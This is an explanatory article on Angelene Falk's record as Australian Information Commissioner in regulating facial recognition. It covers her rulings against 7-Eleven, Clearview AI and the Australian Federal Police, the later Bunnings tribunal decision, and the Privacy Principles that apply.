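# Angelene Falk on regulating facial recognition and biometric AI

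## Who is Angelene Falk, and which privacy rules cover facial recognition?

Angelene Falk is an Australian lawyer who was Australian Information Commissioner from 16 August 2018 to 15 August 2024 and Privacy Commissioner for most of that period. She led the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information, as facial recognition spread through Australian shops and police forces. Falk ruled against the convenience store chain 7-Eleven, the face-search company Clearview AI and the Australian Federal Police over how they handled images of people's faces. She also pressed for new rules in Australia and through the Global Privacy Assembly, the international body of privacy regulators.

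### Career and offices

Falk grew up in Newborough, a small town in Victoria's coal-mining Latrobe Valley. She studied arts and law at Monash University and worked for the state's Equal Opportunity Commission in the early 1990s. In Katherine Sessions's (2022) *Communications Law Bulletin interview with Commissioner Falk*, Falk said she came to privacy through her work as a young industrial and discrimination lawyer, when she saw people reveal someone's HIV status to others who had no need to know it.

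Falk held senior posts at the OAIC from 2012, according to *Angelene Falk*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. She became deputy commissioner in 2016. When Timothy Pilgrim retired from the two top offices in March 2018, she filled both in an acting capacity. Her permanent appointment, for a three-year term, took effect on 16 August 2018, according to GovTech Review's *Australian Privacy Commissioner named* (2018). In August 2021 the government reappointed her for three more years. In the OAIC's *Commissioner Falk reappointed* (2021), she listed "high privacy impact technologies" among the things the office would regulate in her second term.

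In May 2023 the government said it would split the two offices by appointing a separate Privacy Commissioner, with Falk to stay on as Information Commissioner and head of the agency (OAIC, 2023). Carly Kind, who had run the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, became Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024. By then, Falk had told the Attorney-General that she would not seek a third term. According to *Appointment of the Australian Information Commissioner*, by the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, Falk's term as Information Commissioner ended on 15 August 2024 and Elizabeth Tydd succeeded her the next day. Falk appears not to have taken another public post, and her public record on biometrics comes from her years in office.

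The OAIC's investigation of the hardware chain Bunnings is one of the best-known Australian cases on facial recognition, but its outcome is poor evidence of what Falk thought. In a statement to senators, which the OAIC published, Tydd included the investigation among those the office had finalised since July 2024, and Kind was Privacy Commissioner by then.

### How the technology works

OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for shops and other businesses, describes how facial recognition works. A camera captures a digital image of a face. Software extracts the distinctive features into a biometric template (also called a faceprint), a mathematical representation of the face, and the system compares it with one or more templates already on file. The comparison typically produces a similarity score, and the operator chooses the score above which the system reports a match.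 A lower threshold finds more of the people the operator is looking for, but it also flags more people by mistake. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera makes errors more likely.

Much depends on what the system compares a face with. One-to-one matching, or verification, compares a face with a single stored template to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching, or identification, compares a face with a whole database to find out who someone is or whether they are on a list. A shop that wants to spot 200 banned customers has to make a template of everybody who comes in, because the software can't identify the banned customers without comparing every face with the list. Nearly all the faces it processes will therefore belong to people the shop isn't looking for.

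False matches also become more likely as the database grows. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *p*, and the database holds *N* templates, the chance that an innocent person triggers at least one false match is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, treating the comparisons as independent. In a hypothetical but plausible case, *p* is 1 in 100,000 and the watchlist has 1,000 people. Each innocent visitor then has roughly a 1% chance of triggering a false alert, so a store with 5,000 such visitors a day would get about 50 false alerts. The same software, used to check one person against one template, would wrongly accept an impostor only once in 100,000 attempts.

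### The rules that apply

The Privacy Act 1988 is technology-neutral. It applies the same general rules to a face scanner as to a paper form, and neither bans nor permits facial recognition by name. Those rules, the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), bind federal agencies and most organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. A commissioner who objects to a use of facial recognition therefore has to show which principle it breaches.

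The first step is usually to establish that the faces are sensitive information, which gets extra protection. Sensitive information includes biometric templates and facial images used for automated verification or identification. One-to-one matching is therefore covered, although it may be far easier to justify. Deleting images quickly doesn't take a system outside the Act either. Under the OAIC's guide, which follows a 2026 tribunal decision in the Bunnings case, an image counts as collected even if the system holds it only in working memory before discarding it.

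APP 3.3 then sets two conditions for collecting sensitive information, and an organisation must ordinarily meet both. The person must consent, and the collection must be reasonably necessary for one of the organisation's functions or activities. (A government agency may instead show that it is directly related to one.) Valid consent has four elements:

- the person has adequate information beforehand;
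- they agree voluntarily;
- the consent is current and specific;
- they have the capacity to understand and communicate it.

A sign at the entrance is not generally enough to obtain consent. A gym can ask each member for consent when they sign up, but a supermarket open to anyone mostly has no such opportunity.

The less obvious condition is reasonable necessity, which applies even when people consent to a face scan. It includes proportionality, so an organisation has to ask whether the benefits of collecting biometric information clearly outweigh the privacy risks, and whether it could do the job with less of that information or none. Collection isn't necessary just because the technology is available, cheap or convenient.

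APP 3.4 sets out exceptions to the consent requirement. One covers collection that an Australian law or court order requires or authorises. South Australia, for example, requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling. A law that only required venues to exclude barred patrons, without mentioning or directly entailing the technology, would not be enough. Other exceptions, which the Act calls permitted general situations, apply when an organisation reasonably believes collection is necessary for certain purposes. One is to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety, where getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable. Another is to take appropriate action over suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct. The organisation must have objective grounds for its belief. Separate provisions apply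 to enforcement bodies, including police.

APP 3.5 requires organisations to collect personal information by lawful and fair means. Collection is plainly unfair when it involves deception or intimidation, and it can also be unfair when it is unreasonably intrusive. This requirement is separate from APP 3.3, and it becomes important when a company collects images of the faces of people who don't know the company exists.

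Under APP 5, an organisation must take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection of their personal information, whether or not it needs their consent. A clear notice may satisfy APP 5 without giving the organisation valid consent under APP 3.3.

APP 10 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information they collect, use or disclose is accurate, and the OAIC reads this as covering the risk of bias in facial recognition. Falk had raised a related concern in the 2022 interview, when she told Sessions that "the right to privacy is not gender neutral" and named facial recognition among the technologies that can harm women disproportionately. The remark was brief, and she cited no error rates.

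The last relevant principle, APP 1.2, requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that will ensure compliance. The main tool is a privacy impact assessment, a written study done before a project starts that identifies the project's effects on privacy and recommends how to manage, minimise or eliminate them. A binding 2017 code requires federal agencies to do one for any project with a high privacy risk, and the OAIC considers facial recognition projects likely to qualify. For private companies, an assessment is a reasonable step under APP 1.2, and the OAIC thinks they should do one.

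The assessment serves a broader approach, privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a product or system from the start. Falk favoured this approach because "we want to prevent harms occurring at the outset," as she told Sessions. In the Australian Financial Review's *The woman at the heart of your data protection* (2023), she also argued that businesses are best placed to manage privacy risk, and that leaving too much of it to individuals means more harm. Facial recognition fits that argument well, since a shopper can decline to fill in a form but cannot easily avoid showing their face.

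The 2026 guide explains these principles well. They predate Falk's appointment, but some of the guide's detail comes from the Bunnings decision and cannot be attributed to her rulings. The law may change again because the government is consulting on a draft Personal Data Protection Bill, which the Attorney-General's Department describes in *Privacy Reform*.

### What a commissioner could do

The commissioner can investigate a privacy complaint or open an investigation without one. The power to act without a complaint is useful for facial recognition, because people who do not know that a camera has made a template of their face are unlikely to complain about it. But these investigations take staff time that could go to complaints. In *Opening statement delivered by Australian Information Commissioner Angelene Falk* (2024), Falk told a Senate committee that the office had 2,422 privacy complaints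 on hand at the end of February, 422 of them more than a year old. With that backlog, a commissioner's decision to open an investigation is some evidence of what they thought important.

An investigation may end in a determination, a formal ruling on whether the organisation breached the Act. The commissioner can order the organisation to stop the conduct and remedy the breach, for example by destroying the information. A determination binds only the organisation it concerns and does not ban a technology across the economy, though other organisations would be unwise to ignore its reasoning. Courts impose fines, so Falk's office had to go to the Federal Court to seek civil penalties from the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs for failing to protect personal information.

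The rest of the job was persuasion. The commissioner publishes guidance, advises the government on proposed laws and answers senators' questions, including at Senate Estimates, the hearings on agencies' work and spending. Falk could not change the Act herself, so if she thought its general principles were too weak for facial recognition, she had to convince ministers and Parliament.

Organisations can also challenge a determination before a tribunal, which considers the facts and the law afresh and can replace the commissioner's decision with its own. This process, called merits review, is wider than an appeal confined to legal error. Challenges to Falk's rulings went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it on 14 October 2024 (Dreyfus, 2024, *Appointments to the Administrative Review Tribunal*), two months after Falk left.

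In 2025 Kind found that the retailer Kmart had breached privacy law by using facial recognition against refund fraud, and Kmart asked the new tribunal to review the finding. According to an OAIC briefing, the tribunal put the case on hold that November until three weeks after its decision on Bunnings. The Kmart review was still pending in July 2026. Because a review can take this long, a commissioner's determination can stay open to change for a long time and is not conclusive evidence of what the law requires.

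### Whose view is it?

Falk's positions are recorded in several kinds of document, which carry different weight. Interviews, speeches and answers to senators contain her own words and are the best guide to what she cared about. But in a prepared opening statement she was also speaking for the agency, and a remark in an interview may be too loose to show where she would have set a limit. Her comment about women and facial recognition, for instance, shows that she was concerned about unequal effects, but not whether better accuracy would have satisfied her.

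The determinations she signed are more exact. Falk was legally responsible for them and had to give reasons, and she described herself to the Australian Financial Review as "the decision-maker". But a determination applies the existing Act to one set of facts, so a finding that a shop collected faces unlawfully does not show that Falk wanted a complete ban on shops doing so. Nor would finding a practice lawful have meant that she approved of it.

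The OAIC's submissions on reform are more useful for learning what Falk thinks the law ought to be. They are institutional documents, and staff will have done much of the drafting, but Falk led the office and sometimes argued for the proposals herself. In the 2022 interview, for example, she spoke of "our recommendation" to put fairness and accountability at the centre of the Privacy Act and then argued for it. It is reasonable to treat the office's position as hers where she did this, and safer otherwise to attribute it to the OAIC under Falk.

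Resolutions of the Global Privacy Assembly are the least direct evidence of any one person's opinion, because many regulators with different national laws have to agree on the wording. The resolutions are not binding. Falk sat on the Assembly's executive committee and chaired its subcommittee on strategic direction. She probably supported the general direction of the resolutions adopted while she held those roles, but not necessarily every sentence.

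## When did Falk think a shop could scan its customers' faces?

Falk decided one case about facial recognition in shops. In *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, Falk (2021) found that the convenience store chain had unlawfully collected facial images of people who filled in a customer survey. Her reasons explain in some detail what a retailer has to prove, but they don't settle what she would have let a shop do about theft or violence, because 7-Eleven was only trying to keep its survey results reliable.

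### The 7-Eleven tablets

From June 2020 to August 2021, customers in 700 7-Eleven stores could rate their visit on a tablet. The tablet's camera photographed each customer when they started the survey and again when they finished. The tablet held the pictures for about 20 seconds, uploaded them to a server that an outside supplier controlled, and deleted its copies. The supplier's software turned each picture into a faceprint and estimated the person's age and gender. It then compared the faceprint with all the others from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. If two were very similar, the software flagged the corresponding survey answers as possibly fake, and the supplier left them out of its reports to 7-Eleven. Customers completed about 1.6 million surveys in the first ten months.

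The only example 7-Eleven gave of a fake response was a staff member posing as a customer to praise their own work several times. The company also wanted a rough idea of who was answering. The supplier kept the photographs for seven days. 7-Eleven first told the OAIC that the faceprints were also kept for seven days, then said they had no set retention period. Falk took this to mean that the supplier kept them indefinitely.

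7-Eleven argued that the facial images and faceprints were not personal information. It said that it did not use the images to identify, monitor or track anyone, that only a few of the supplier's engineers could see unblurred faces, and that a faceprint was a random string of characters with no use outside the matching software. Falk answered that a person can be identifiable without being named, as long as someone or some machine can distinguish them from everyone else in a group. The software had to do that to catch people who answered twice. The same reasoning would apply to almost any system that recognises a returning face.

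The company also said that the supplier had collected the images and that 7-Eleven had no access to them. Falk accepted that 7-Eleven may have had no access, but found that it had still collected the images, because the tablets were in its stores at its request and for its purposes, and its contract gave it control over the data. She found this even though the tablet itself stored each picture for only 20 seconds.

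On consent, 7-Eleven pointed out that the survey was voluntary. A customer who objected could ignore the tablet or stay out of the shop, and there were notices at the entrance. One of the three versions said that by entering "you consent to facial recognition cameras capturing and storing your image". Falk agreed that nobody had to use the tablet, but she did not accept that rating a shop meant agreeing to a face scan. Nothing on or near the tablet mentioned one. The notices showed what looked like a CCTV camera, so customers who read them might have thought of security footage rather than the survey. The online privacy policy gave "identity verification" as the reason for collecting biometric information, but the tablets were not there for that purpose. The policy also asked for a single consent to many uses of personal information, so customers could not accept some and refuse others.

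Falk said a company that wants sensitive information should ask for it expressly, at the time and separately from its privacy policy, and should say what it will collect, who will receive it and why. She said 7-Eleven could have put a notice on or beside the tablet for customers to read before the camera took its first picture, which she considered practical and cost-effective.

### How Falk weighed the benefit against the harm

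A proper notice and a consent button would not have made the system lawful, because Falk also found that 7-Eleven did not need to scan its customers' faces. She accepted that a retailer may legitimately try to understand and improve its customers' experience, and that "necessary" does not have to mean indispensable. But the collection must be reasonably appropriate and adapted to its purpose, not just helpful, desirable or convenient, and the company has to justify it.

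Falk thought the risk of 7-Eleven collecting faceprints was out of proportion to its aim of improving shop visits. Nobody can replace a face as a bank replaces a stolen card, so misuse of a faceprint could harm someone for a long time. 7-Eleven could also have got the same information less intrusively. The survey could have asked people for their age range and gender, and whether they had already answered in that store in the last 20 hours. The company could have dealt with dishonest employees through ordinary management. It had not done a privacy impact assessment, which might have identified these alternatives.

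The extra survey question is the least convincing part of Falk's argument. An employee who poses as a customer to inflate their own rating would presumably lie about having done it before. Falk made a stronger point when she noted that 7-Eleven did not know how common fake responses were, because the supplier removed them from its reports without giving a total. The company was therefore defending face scans in 700 stores without knowing how big a problem they solved.

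Falk added that even proof of fake responses would not have made the collection reasonably necessary. This suggests that she saw some commercial aims as too minor to justify biometrics, however well the technology works. When the OAIC (2021) announced the ruling, she repeated that any benefits to the business "were not proportional to the impact on privacy".

Falk ordered 7-Eleven not to repeat the conduct, to destroy all the faceprints within 90 days and to confirm in writing that it had done so. She rejected de-identification as an alternative because the whole purpose of the tool was to identify people. She did not order compensation. After seeing the OAIC's preliminary findings, 7-Eleven had already told its supplier to switch off the cameras, and Falk thanked the company for its candour.

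In April 2023, 7-Eleven told the OAIC that an automatic setting in new devices had re-enabled facial recognition in 54 stores. It had run for about 12 months and captured 45,874 facial images before anyone noticed. Although the 2021 ruling had barred 7-Eleven from repeating the conduct, the OAIC investigated and closed the matter without further action. It was satisfied that the reactivation was accidental, that 7-Eleven had reported it voluntarily and that the supplier had deleted the images. 7-Eleven and the supplier had also added a company-wide off switch and an hourly check of every device. The OAIC announced the outcome in the agency's name, so it is weaker evidence of Falk's own view than the ruling she signed.

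### Would theft or violence justify it?

In June 2022 the consumer group CHOICE reported that three large retailers, Bunnings (hardware), Kmart (discount goods) and The Good Guys (appliances), were using facial recognition on their customers. Their reasons were much stronger than 7-Eleven's. In statements reproduced in 10 Play's *Statement from a Kmart Spokesperson*, Kmart said it was trialling the technology for safety and loss prevention, including against refund fraud, and Bunnings said it used the technology solely to keep people safe and prevent unlawful activity. Kmart said it told customers about it through entrance signs and its privacy policy.

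Falk responded in a statement on 16 June (OAIC, 2022). She called deterring theft and creating a safe environment "important goals", a greater concession than she had made to 7-Eleven. But she said retailers had to be able to show that it was "a proportionate response to collect the facial templates of all of their customers", and should consider whether something less intrusive would be enough.

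The statement also appealed to public opinion. In a 2020 survey for the OAIC, 52% of Australians were uncomfortable with a retail store collecting their biometric information when they shopped, and 25% were comfortable. The figures show how people feel about ordinary shopping, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would accept a scan to protect staff from assault. Falk also told retailers that the Act generally required "clear consent", without discussing the exceptions for serious threats and unlawful activity, which later decided the Bunnings case.

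CHOICE followed its report with a formal complaint on 24 June. Within days The Good Guys paused a trial in two Melbourne stores, while Kmart and Bunnings kept using facial recognition, according to The New Daily's *Kmart, Bunnings stick with in-store facial recognition despite probe* (2022). On 12 July the OAIC (2022) opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart but made only preliminary inquiries of The Good Guys. Bunnings and Kmart then suspended their systems too.

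Senators asked Falk about the cases at Senate Estimates on 13 February 2023. She said the investigations were "substantially progressed" and that both companies had made submissions. Gizmodo Australia quoted her as saying that facial recognition "is of concern, in that it is an impact on privacy", and that retailers should use it only where it was reasonably necessary for their functions. She said the office was investigating proportionality. Brookes reported in *Bunnings, Kmart facial recognition probe to be complete within months* that she would not give a definite answer when a senator asked whether retailers who scanned customers were breaking the law. That was proper for someone who might have to decide the cases, but it means her evidence can't be read as a finding against either company.

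She also explained that The Good Guys had avoided an investigation because it had suspended its system and said it did not intend to bring it back. As a result, no regulator has ruled on whether that trial was lawful.

The two investigations were seven months old by then, and Falk expected a result by the end of June 2023. The office aimed to finish 80% of the investigations it started itself within 12 months. iTnews' *Bunnings and Kmart facial recognition probe set to finish by July* quoted her as saying that this target "has been a challenge for us" because the office's cases in general had become more complex. Both retail investigations missed the target and were still unfinished when she handed over the privacy role in February 2024.

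### Bunnings wins on consent

Carly Kind, Falk's successor as Privacy Commissioner, decided both cases. In November 2024 she published her ruling against Bunnings, which had run a facial recognition system in more than 60 stores in New South Wales and Victoria between 2018 and 2021. The cameras scanned everyone who came in and compared them with a list of people the company considered a risk. Kind accepted that Bunnings meant well and that its staff faced violence. But in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she called the technology "the most intrusive option" because it affected every visitor, not only the high-risk ones. She added, in almost the same words Falk had used about 7-Eleven, that being "helpful or convenient" did not make it justifiable.

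Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the case, and on 4 February 2026 the tribunal set aside Kind's main finding, that the company had breached APP 3.3. Bunnings had collected sensitive information without customers' consent, but the tribunal held that an exception applied. Bright Law's *Case note* identifies the exception as the permitted general situation for unlawful activity, here retail crime by repeat offenders. According to the OAIC, the tribunal limited its approval to combatting retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence, abuse and intimidation.

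The evidence for this was substantial. Bunnings showed the tribunal footage of threatening incidents with weapons in its stores. According to OHS Reps' *BUNNINGS WINS APPEAL TO USE FACIAL RECOGNITION*, the tribunal accepted that identifying a dangerous person at the door was safer than confronting someone already holding stolen goods. Bunnings stores are also large, have several entrances and exits, and sell axes and drills.

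Repeat offending matters too, since a watchlist only helps against people the shop already knows. Bunnings estimates that the top 10% of offenders account for two-thirds of its thefts, according to Michael West Media's *Crime ‘entitled’ Bunnings to snag shoppers’ facial data* (2026). If so, the average offender in that group commits about 18 times as much theft as the average offender outside it, and keeping out fairly few people could prevent a lot of theft.

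According to The Nightly's *Bunnings wins appeal over use of facial recognition technology*, Wesfarmers, which owns Bunnings and Kmart, has reported 13,500 threatening incidents in its shops over 12 months, including more than 1,000 physical assaults. These are the company's own counts, from well after the trial. They show that shop workers face a serious problem, but they don't measure how much of it facial recognition would prevent.

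The tribunal rejected Bunnings' argument that it never "collected" most faces, because its system processed and deleted the data of people who weren't on the list in 0.00417 seconds. MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach* quotes that figure from the company's managing director, Michael Schneider. Falk had treated 20 seconds on a tablet as collection, and a few milliseconds now counts too. Quick deletion probably still helped Bunnings. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, Kind noted that the tribunal had highlighted the company's security and data minimisation measures before it found the use justified. 7-Eleven, by contrast, had no date for deleting its faceprints.

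The tribunal also upheld the findings that Bunnings had breached APP 5 and APP 1. Bunnings had not given customers proper notice, and it should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment before it turned the cameras on. Its privacy policy was also inadequate. Schneider accepted the criticism of the company's signs, processes and policy.

### What is left of Falk's test?

The tribunal was reviewing Kind's ruling, not Falk's, so the 7-Eleven determination still stands, as does much of Falk's reasoning. According to the OAIC, the tribunal agreed that a retailer relying on the exception must consider whether facial recognition is a suitable and effective response to the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives are available, and whether its use is proportionate. Falk had asked 7-Eleven much the same questions. The survey tablets would very likely fail again today because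 they had nothing to do with crime or safety, and 7-Eleven could not say how many fake answers they caught.

Two points in her approach look weaker after the Bunnings case. Falk had counted the lack of a privacy impact assessment against 7-Eleven when deciding whether it needed to collect customers' faces. Bunnings had no adequate assessment either, but the tribunal treated that as a separate breach that did not make the collection itself unlawful. Falk had also told retailers to justify scanning every customer, without ruling it out, and the tribunal has now accepted Bunnings' justification. In 2022 she described "clear consent" as the general rule, but under the tribunal's decision a shop does not need it if it has a serious enough crime problem and good enough evidence of it.

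Opinions differ on how many shops can meet that standard. Kind did not appeal, and told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". A commentary published by Monash University, *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, was more pessimistic. According to Inglis (2026), in *Bunnings ID face-to-face*, Schneider briefed Tasmania's police minister about a month after the ruling on the company's wish to use the technology in stores again.

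The OAIC's guide, updated in July 2026, makes it harder for a chain to roll out facial recognition quickly across the country. A chain may cover several shops in one assessment only if they are substantially similar, and it should record why it thinks so. The chain has to consider each shop's history of threats, size, entrances and products. Its privacy policy must mention facial recognition specifically, not just video surveillance. A shop that hires a supplier remains responsible for the system and should keep checking how it is configured.

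The share of Australians who see facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks they face rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2020 ones, which measured how comfortable people were with shops collecting biometrics. They also don't show how many of the 45% would object to a system aimed at violent offenders.

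Kmart's case will test how far the Bunnings decision goes. The refund-fraud system that Kind ruled against in August 2025 ran in 28 stores, with cameras at the entrances and returns desks, according to Maddocks' *Different face, familiar story* (2025). Refund fraud is unlawful, so the same exception may be available. But it is less serious than an assault, and most people who walk into a Kmart aren't there to return anything. On Falk's approach, the company would have to explain why it needed to scan them and why it couldn't make better checks at the returns desk instead. The tribunal has scheduled hearings for early 2027.

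## What did Falk object to in Clearview AI and its trial by police?

Clearview AI is an American company that offers police a search engine for faces. Unlike 7-Eleven customers, who could see the tablet, most people in Clearview's database had never dealt with the company and had no reason to know it held their picture. Falk ruled against Clearview in October 2021. Two months later she ruled against the Australian Federal Police (AFP), whose officers had tried the product before anyone assessed the privacy risks.

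### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software visits public websites and copies the facial images it finds, along with the data attached to them. According to *Case study*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, the company stores the images on servers outside Australia and keeps a separate database of "vectors", a form of biometric template made from the faces. When a customer uploads a photo, the software returns stored images that are similar enough. Each result links to the page where the picture appeared, which may well give the person's name or workplace. Clearview's image database held more than three billion images when Falk ruled.

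Clearview gave trials to some Australian police forces between October 2019 and March 2020. iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* names the Australian Federal Police and the Victorian, Queensland and South Australian forces, and reports that the trials were free.

Falk's office and its British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a joint investigation in July 2020. They gathered evidence together, but each applied its own country's law and examined its own police. Falk said the partnership had helped both offices "contribute to an international position", according to the OAIC (2021). Sadler noted in *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians* that Falk's ruling came out nearly two years after the Australian inquiries began.

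### The five breaches

Falk signed the determination on 14 October 2021, and the OAIC (2021) published it on 3 November. She found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent (APP 3.3) and personal information by unfair means (APP 3.5). She also found that it had not taken reasonable steps to tell people about the collection (APP 5), to ensure that the information it disclosed to customers was accurate (APP 10), or to set up practices and systems for complying with the law (APP 1.2). She ordered the company to stop collecting facial images and templates from individuals in Australia and to destroy those it already had.

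It's hard to see how Clearview could have met the consent requirement and still sold the same service. Unlike 7-Eleven, it had no contact with the people whose faces it collected, and a database of volunteers would be little use for identifying an unknown suspect.

Falk's broader objection was that covertly collecting such sensitive information was "unreasonably intrusive and unfair". She objected to the method as well as the missing paperwork. The unfairness finding held up least well when Clearview challenged the ruling.

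Accuracy is a harder problem for Clearview than for a shop because its database is so much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100 million comparisons. A search of three billion images would then produce about 30 false matches on average. A careless detective might treat the closest match as an identification rather than a lead to check. LSJ, a legal journal, listed misidentification first in its summary of the case's lessons for lawyers.

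### What harm did Falk see?

Falk answered the argument that these pictures were already public by saying that people had posted them for a different purpose. She said Australians who use social media or professional networking sites don't expect a company to turn their faces into templates for "completely unrelated identification purposes". Anyone who finds the page can see a holiday photo, but once Clearview has copied it, a stranger with a picture of the same face can find the page without knowing the person's name. The person can't easily tell that this has happened.

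She named children and victims of crime as especially vulnerable, because Clearview's customers could search for their images too. A search could identify someone who has moved away from a violent partner and no longer uses their old name. Falk also repeated her concern from the 7-Eleven case that nobody can cancel or reissue a face, and added that criminals might copy biometric information and use it for identity theft. People in the database also risked being mistaken for someone else.

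Falk's widest claim was that Clearview's scraping of images might harm "the personal freedoms of all Australians who perceive themselves to be under surveillance", though she said only a fraction of the people in those images would ever be connected with a police investigation. This is the least certain of the harms, because Falk said only that it "may" occur and someone who has never heard of Clearview won't feel watched by it. But people who know about such a database can't tell whether they are in it, so they may become more careful about what they post or which events they attend.

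Falk weighed these harms against any public benefit and concluded that the effects on privacy were not "necessary, legitimate and proportionate". She also doubted that the technology would remain limited to police use. Clearview's patent application described possible uses in dating, retail, paying social benefits and controlling entry to buildings. A patent application doesn't prove that a company plans to sell its technology for the uses described, but it weakens a defence based on the product's value to detectives.

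### Clearview's defences

Falk rejected Clearview's argument that the information it handled was not personal information, as she had rejected 7-Eleven's similar argument about its faceprints. The argument was even weaker in Clearview's case, since customers used its service to identify people.

Clearview's better argument was that the Privacy Act did not apply to it because it was based in the United States. Falk replied that it collected biometric information from Australians automatically, repeatedly, on a large scale and for profit, and that this was "fundamental to their commercial enterprise". In her view, a company could do business in Australia by collecting the data it relied on there, even if it had no office or paying customers in the country.

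Clearview also said that it had stopped offering its service to Australian police soon after the investigation began, but Lander & Rogers report that it kept collecting images from servers in Australia. IT Pro's *Clearview AI ordered to cease data scraping in Australia* reports that the company said Falk had misunderstood how it operated and that it would appeal.

### The federal police trial

The AFP ruling followed on 16 December 2021. Officers from the AFP-led Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation had free trials of Clearview between 2 November 2019 and 22 January 2020. According to the OAIC (2021), they uploaded facial images of Australians to see how well the tool worked and, in some cases, to try to identify suspects and victims in active investigations.

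Falk did not dismiss the use of facial recognition to identify children in abuse images. She said that facial recognition and similar technologies "may provide public benefit where they are accompanied by appropriate safeguards". She objected to the AFP sending pictures of suspects and victims to a foreign company without assessing its security, accuracy or safeguards. She said there had been "a number of red flags" about the company's offer.

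Falk found that the AFP had committed two breaches. It had not done the privacy impact assessment that the code for federal agencies required, and it had not taken reasonable steps under APP 1.2 to set up systems that would ensure it met that requirement. The AFP lacked adequate ways to identify and record trials of new investigative tools, and its compulsory privacy training included too little about assessments.

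She ordered the AFP to hire an independent assessor to look for remaining weaknesses. The AFP then had to report to the OAIC, make any necessary changes the assessor recommended, and ensure that relevant staff completed updated privacy training. The legal blog barnoldlaw's *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021) called the determination "somewhat belatedly" issued and its effect uncertain. The criticism of the delay is fair, since the trial had ended almost two years earlier. The orders could improve how the AFP vetted its next tool, but they did little for the people whose faces its officers had already uploaded.

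Falk also did not decide whether the police could have used Clearview after a proper assessment. Any serious assessment would have covered the source of Clearview's three billion pictures, and Falk had just ruled that its collection of Australians' images was unlawful. It would have been difficult to write safeguards that solved that problem. A police database built from lawfully collected images would raise different questions, and her ruling does not prohibit one.

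### Why assess a tool before using it?

The AFP case is the clearest practical argument for privacy by design, and for Falk's view that organisations should do privacy impact assessments before they start. Once an officer has uploaded a victim's photo to a company's server, the police depend on that company to protect and delete it. Assessing the risk six months later doesn't undo the upload.

This kind of check is easy to miss in a free trial, because nobody has to approve a large purchase and a small team can start using the software before the agency's lawyers have heard of it. LSJ warned that even free trials of software may fall under the Privacy Act. Falk said the gaps in the AFP's systems mattered particularly for teams that look for new investigative methods. Her orders therefore dealt with how the whole agency identified risky projects, not just one unit's use of one product.

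The AFP's assessment should have covered what Clearview would do with the uploaded images, how often its results were wrong and what officers had to check before acting on a match. Answering these questions is useful even if an agency then decides to go ahead.

An agency that badly wants a tool can still write a long assessment in its favour, so requiring an assessment doesn't by itself stop a bad project. Falk's position makes more sense if the assessment adds to the rules about necessity and consent, as it later did in the Bunnings case.

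### Did Clearview win its appeal?

Clearview applied to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 3 November 2021, the day the OAIC published the ruling. The tribunal gave reasons on 8 May 2023, finding that the Privacy Act applied to Clearview and that the company had breached it, but left the terms of its final decision to a further hearing. Clearview withdrew on 8 August, before the tribunal could decide what the company had to do. The OAIC set out these dates in a written answer to a senator in 2024. Some press accounts say only that Clearview later abandoned the case, which gives the impression that the tribunal never reached a view.

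In its May ruling, the tribunal considered four of the principles Falk had relied on and found breaches of two, according to Lander & Rogers.

| Falk's finding in 2021 | The tribunal in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information collected without consent (APP 3.3) | Breach |
| Unfair collection (APP 3.5) | No breach |
| No reasonable steps to notify people (APP 5) | No breach |
| No reasonable steps to ensure accuracy (APP 10) | Not among the four principles considered |
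| Inadequate practices and systems (APP 1.2) | Breach, as a result of the breach of APP 3.3 |

Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023) also reports that the tribunal did not consider the scraping unfair. But Clearview withdrew, so the tribunal never replaced Falk's determination with its own decision, and all her findings and orders remain in force. Anyone who cites the case to show that scraping faces is unfair should add that the tribunal disagreed. The finding on consent is much safer to rely on.

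The tribunal agreed with Falk's conclusion on jurisdiction but not with all of her office's arguments. Smith, Bloch and colleagues (2023), in *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*, explain that a foreign company can carry on business in Australia through repeated acts there that support its business, even if a machine performs them and they earn no money themselves. Clearview's software repeatedly took images from Australian servers, and collecting images was essential to its product. Tribunal member Damien O'Donovan wrote, in a passage quoted by Shepparton News, that the company was carrying on business in Australia as long as this continued.

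The tribunal rejected two other OAIC arguments. It found that Clearview did not do business in Australia by copying Australians' pictures from a social network's overseas servers, or from a website with an Australian address but a foreign host, because in both cases one offshore computer was getting data from another. The regulator's power over such companies therefore depends partly on chance, since people seldom know which country stores their photos. A scraper that avoided Australian servers might escape the Act while still collecting photos of millions of Australians' faces.

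A 2022 amendment, however, removed the requirement that a foreign company also collect or hold personal information in Australia. Smith and colleagues read the tribunal's reasons to mean that, once the Act applied to a foreign company, it now covered everything the company did with personal information anywhere in the world. They say this is generally acknowledged to be a drafting accident, and the government's 2023 review of the Act proposed limiting the rule to information connected with Australia.

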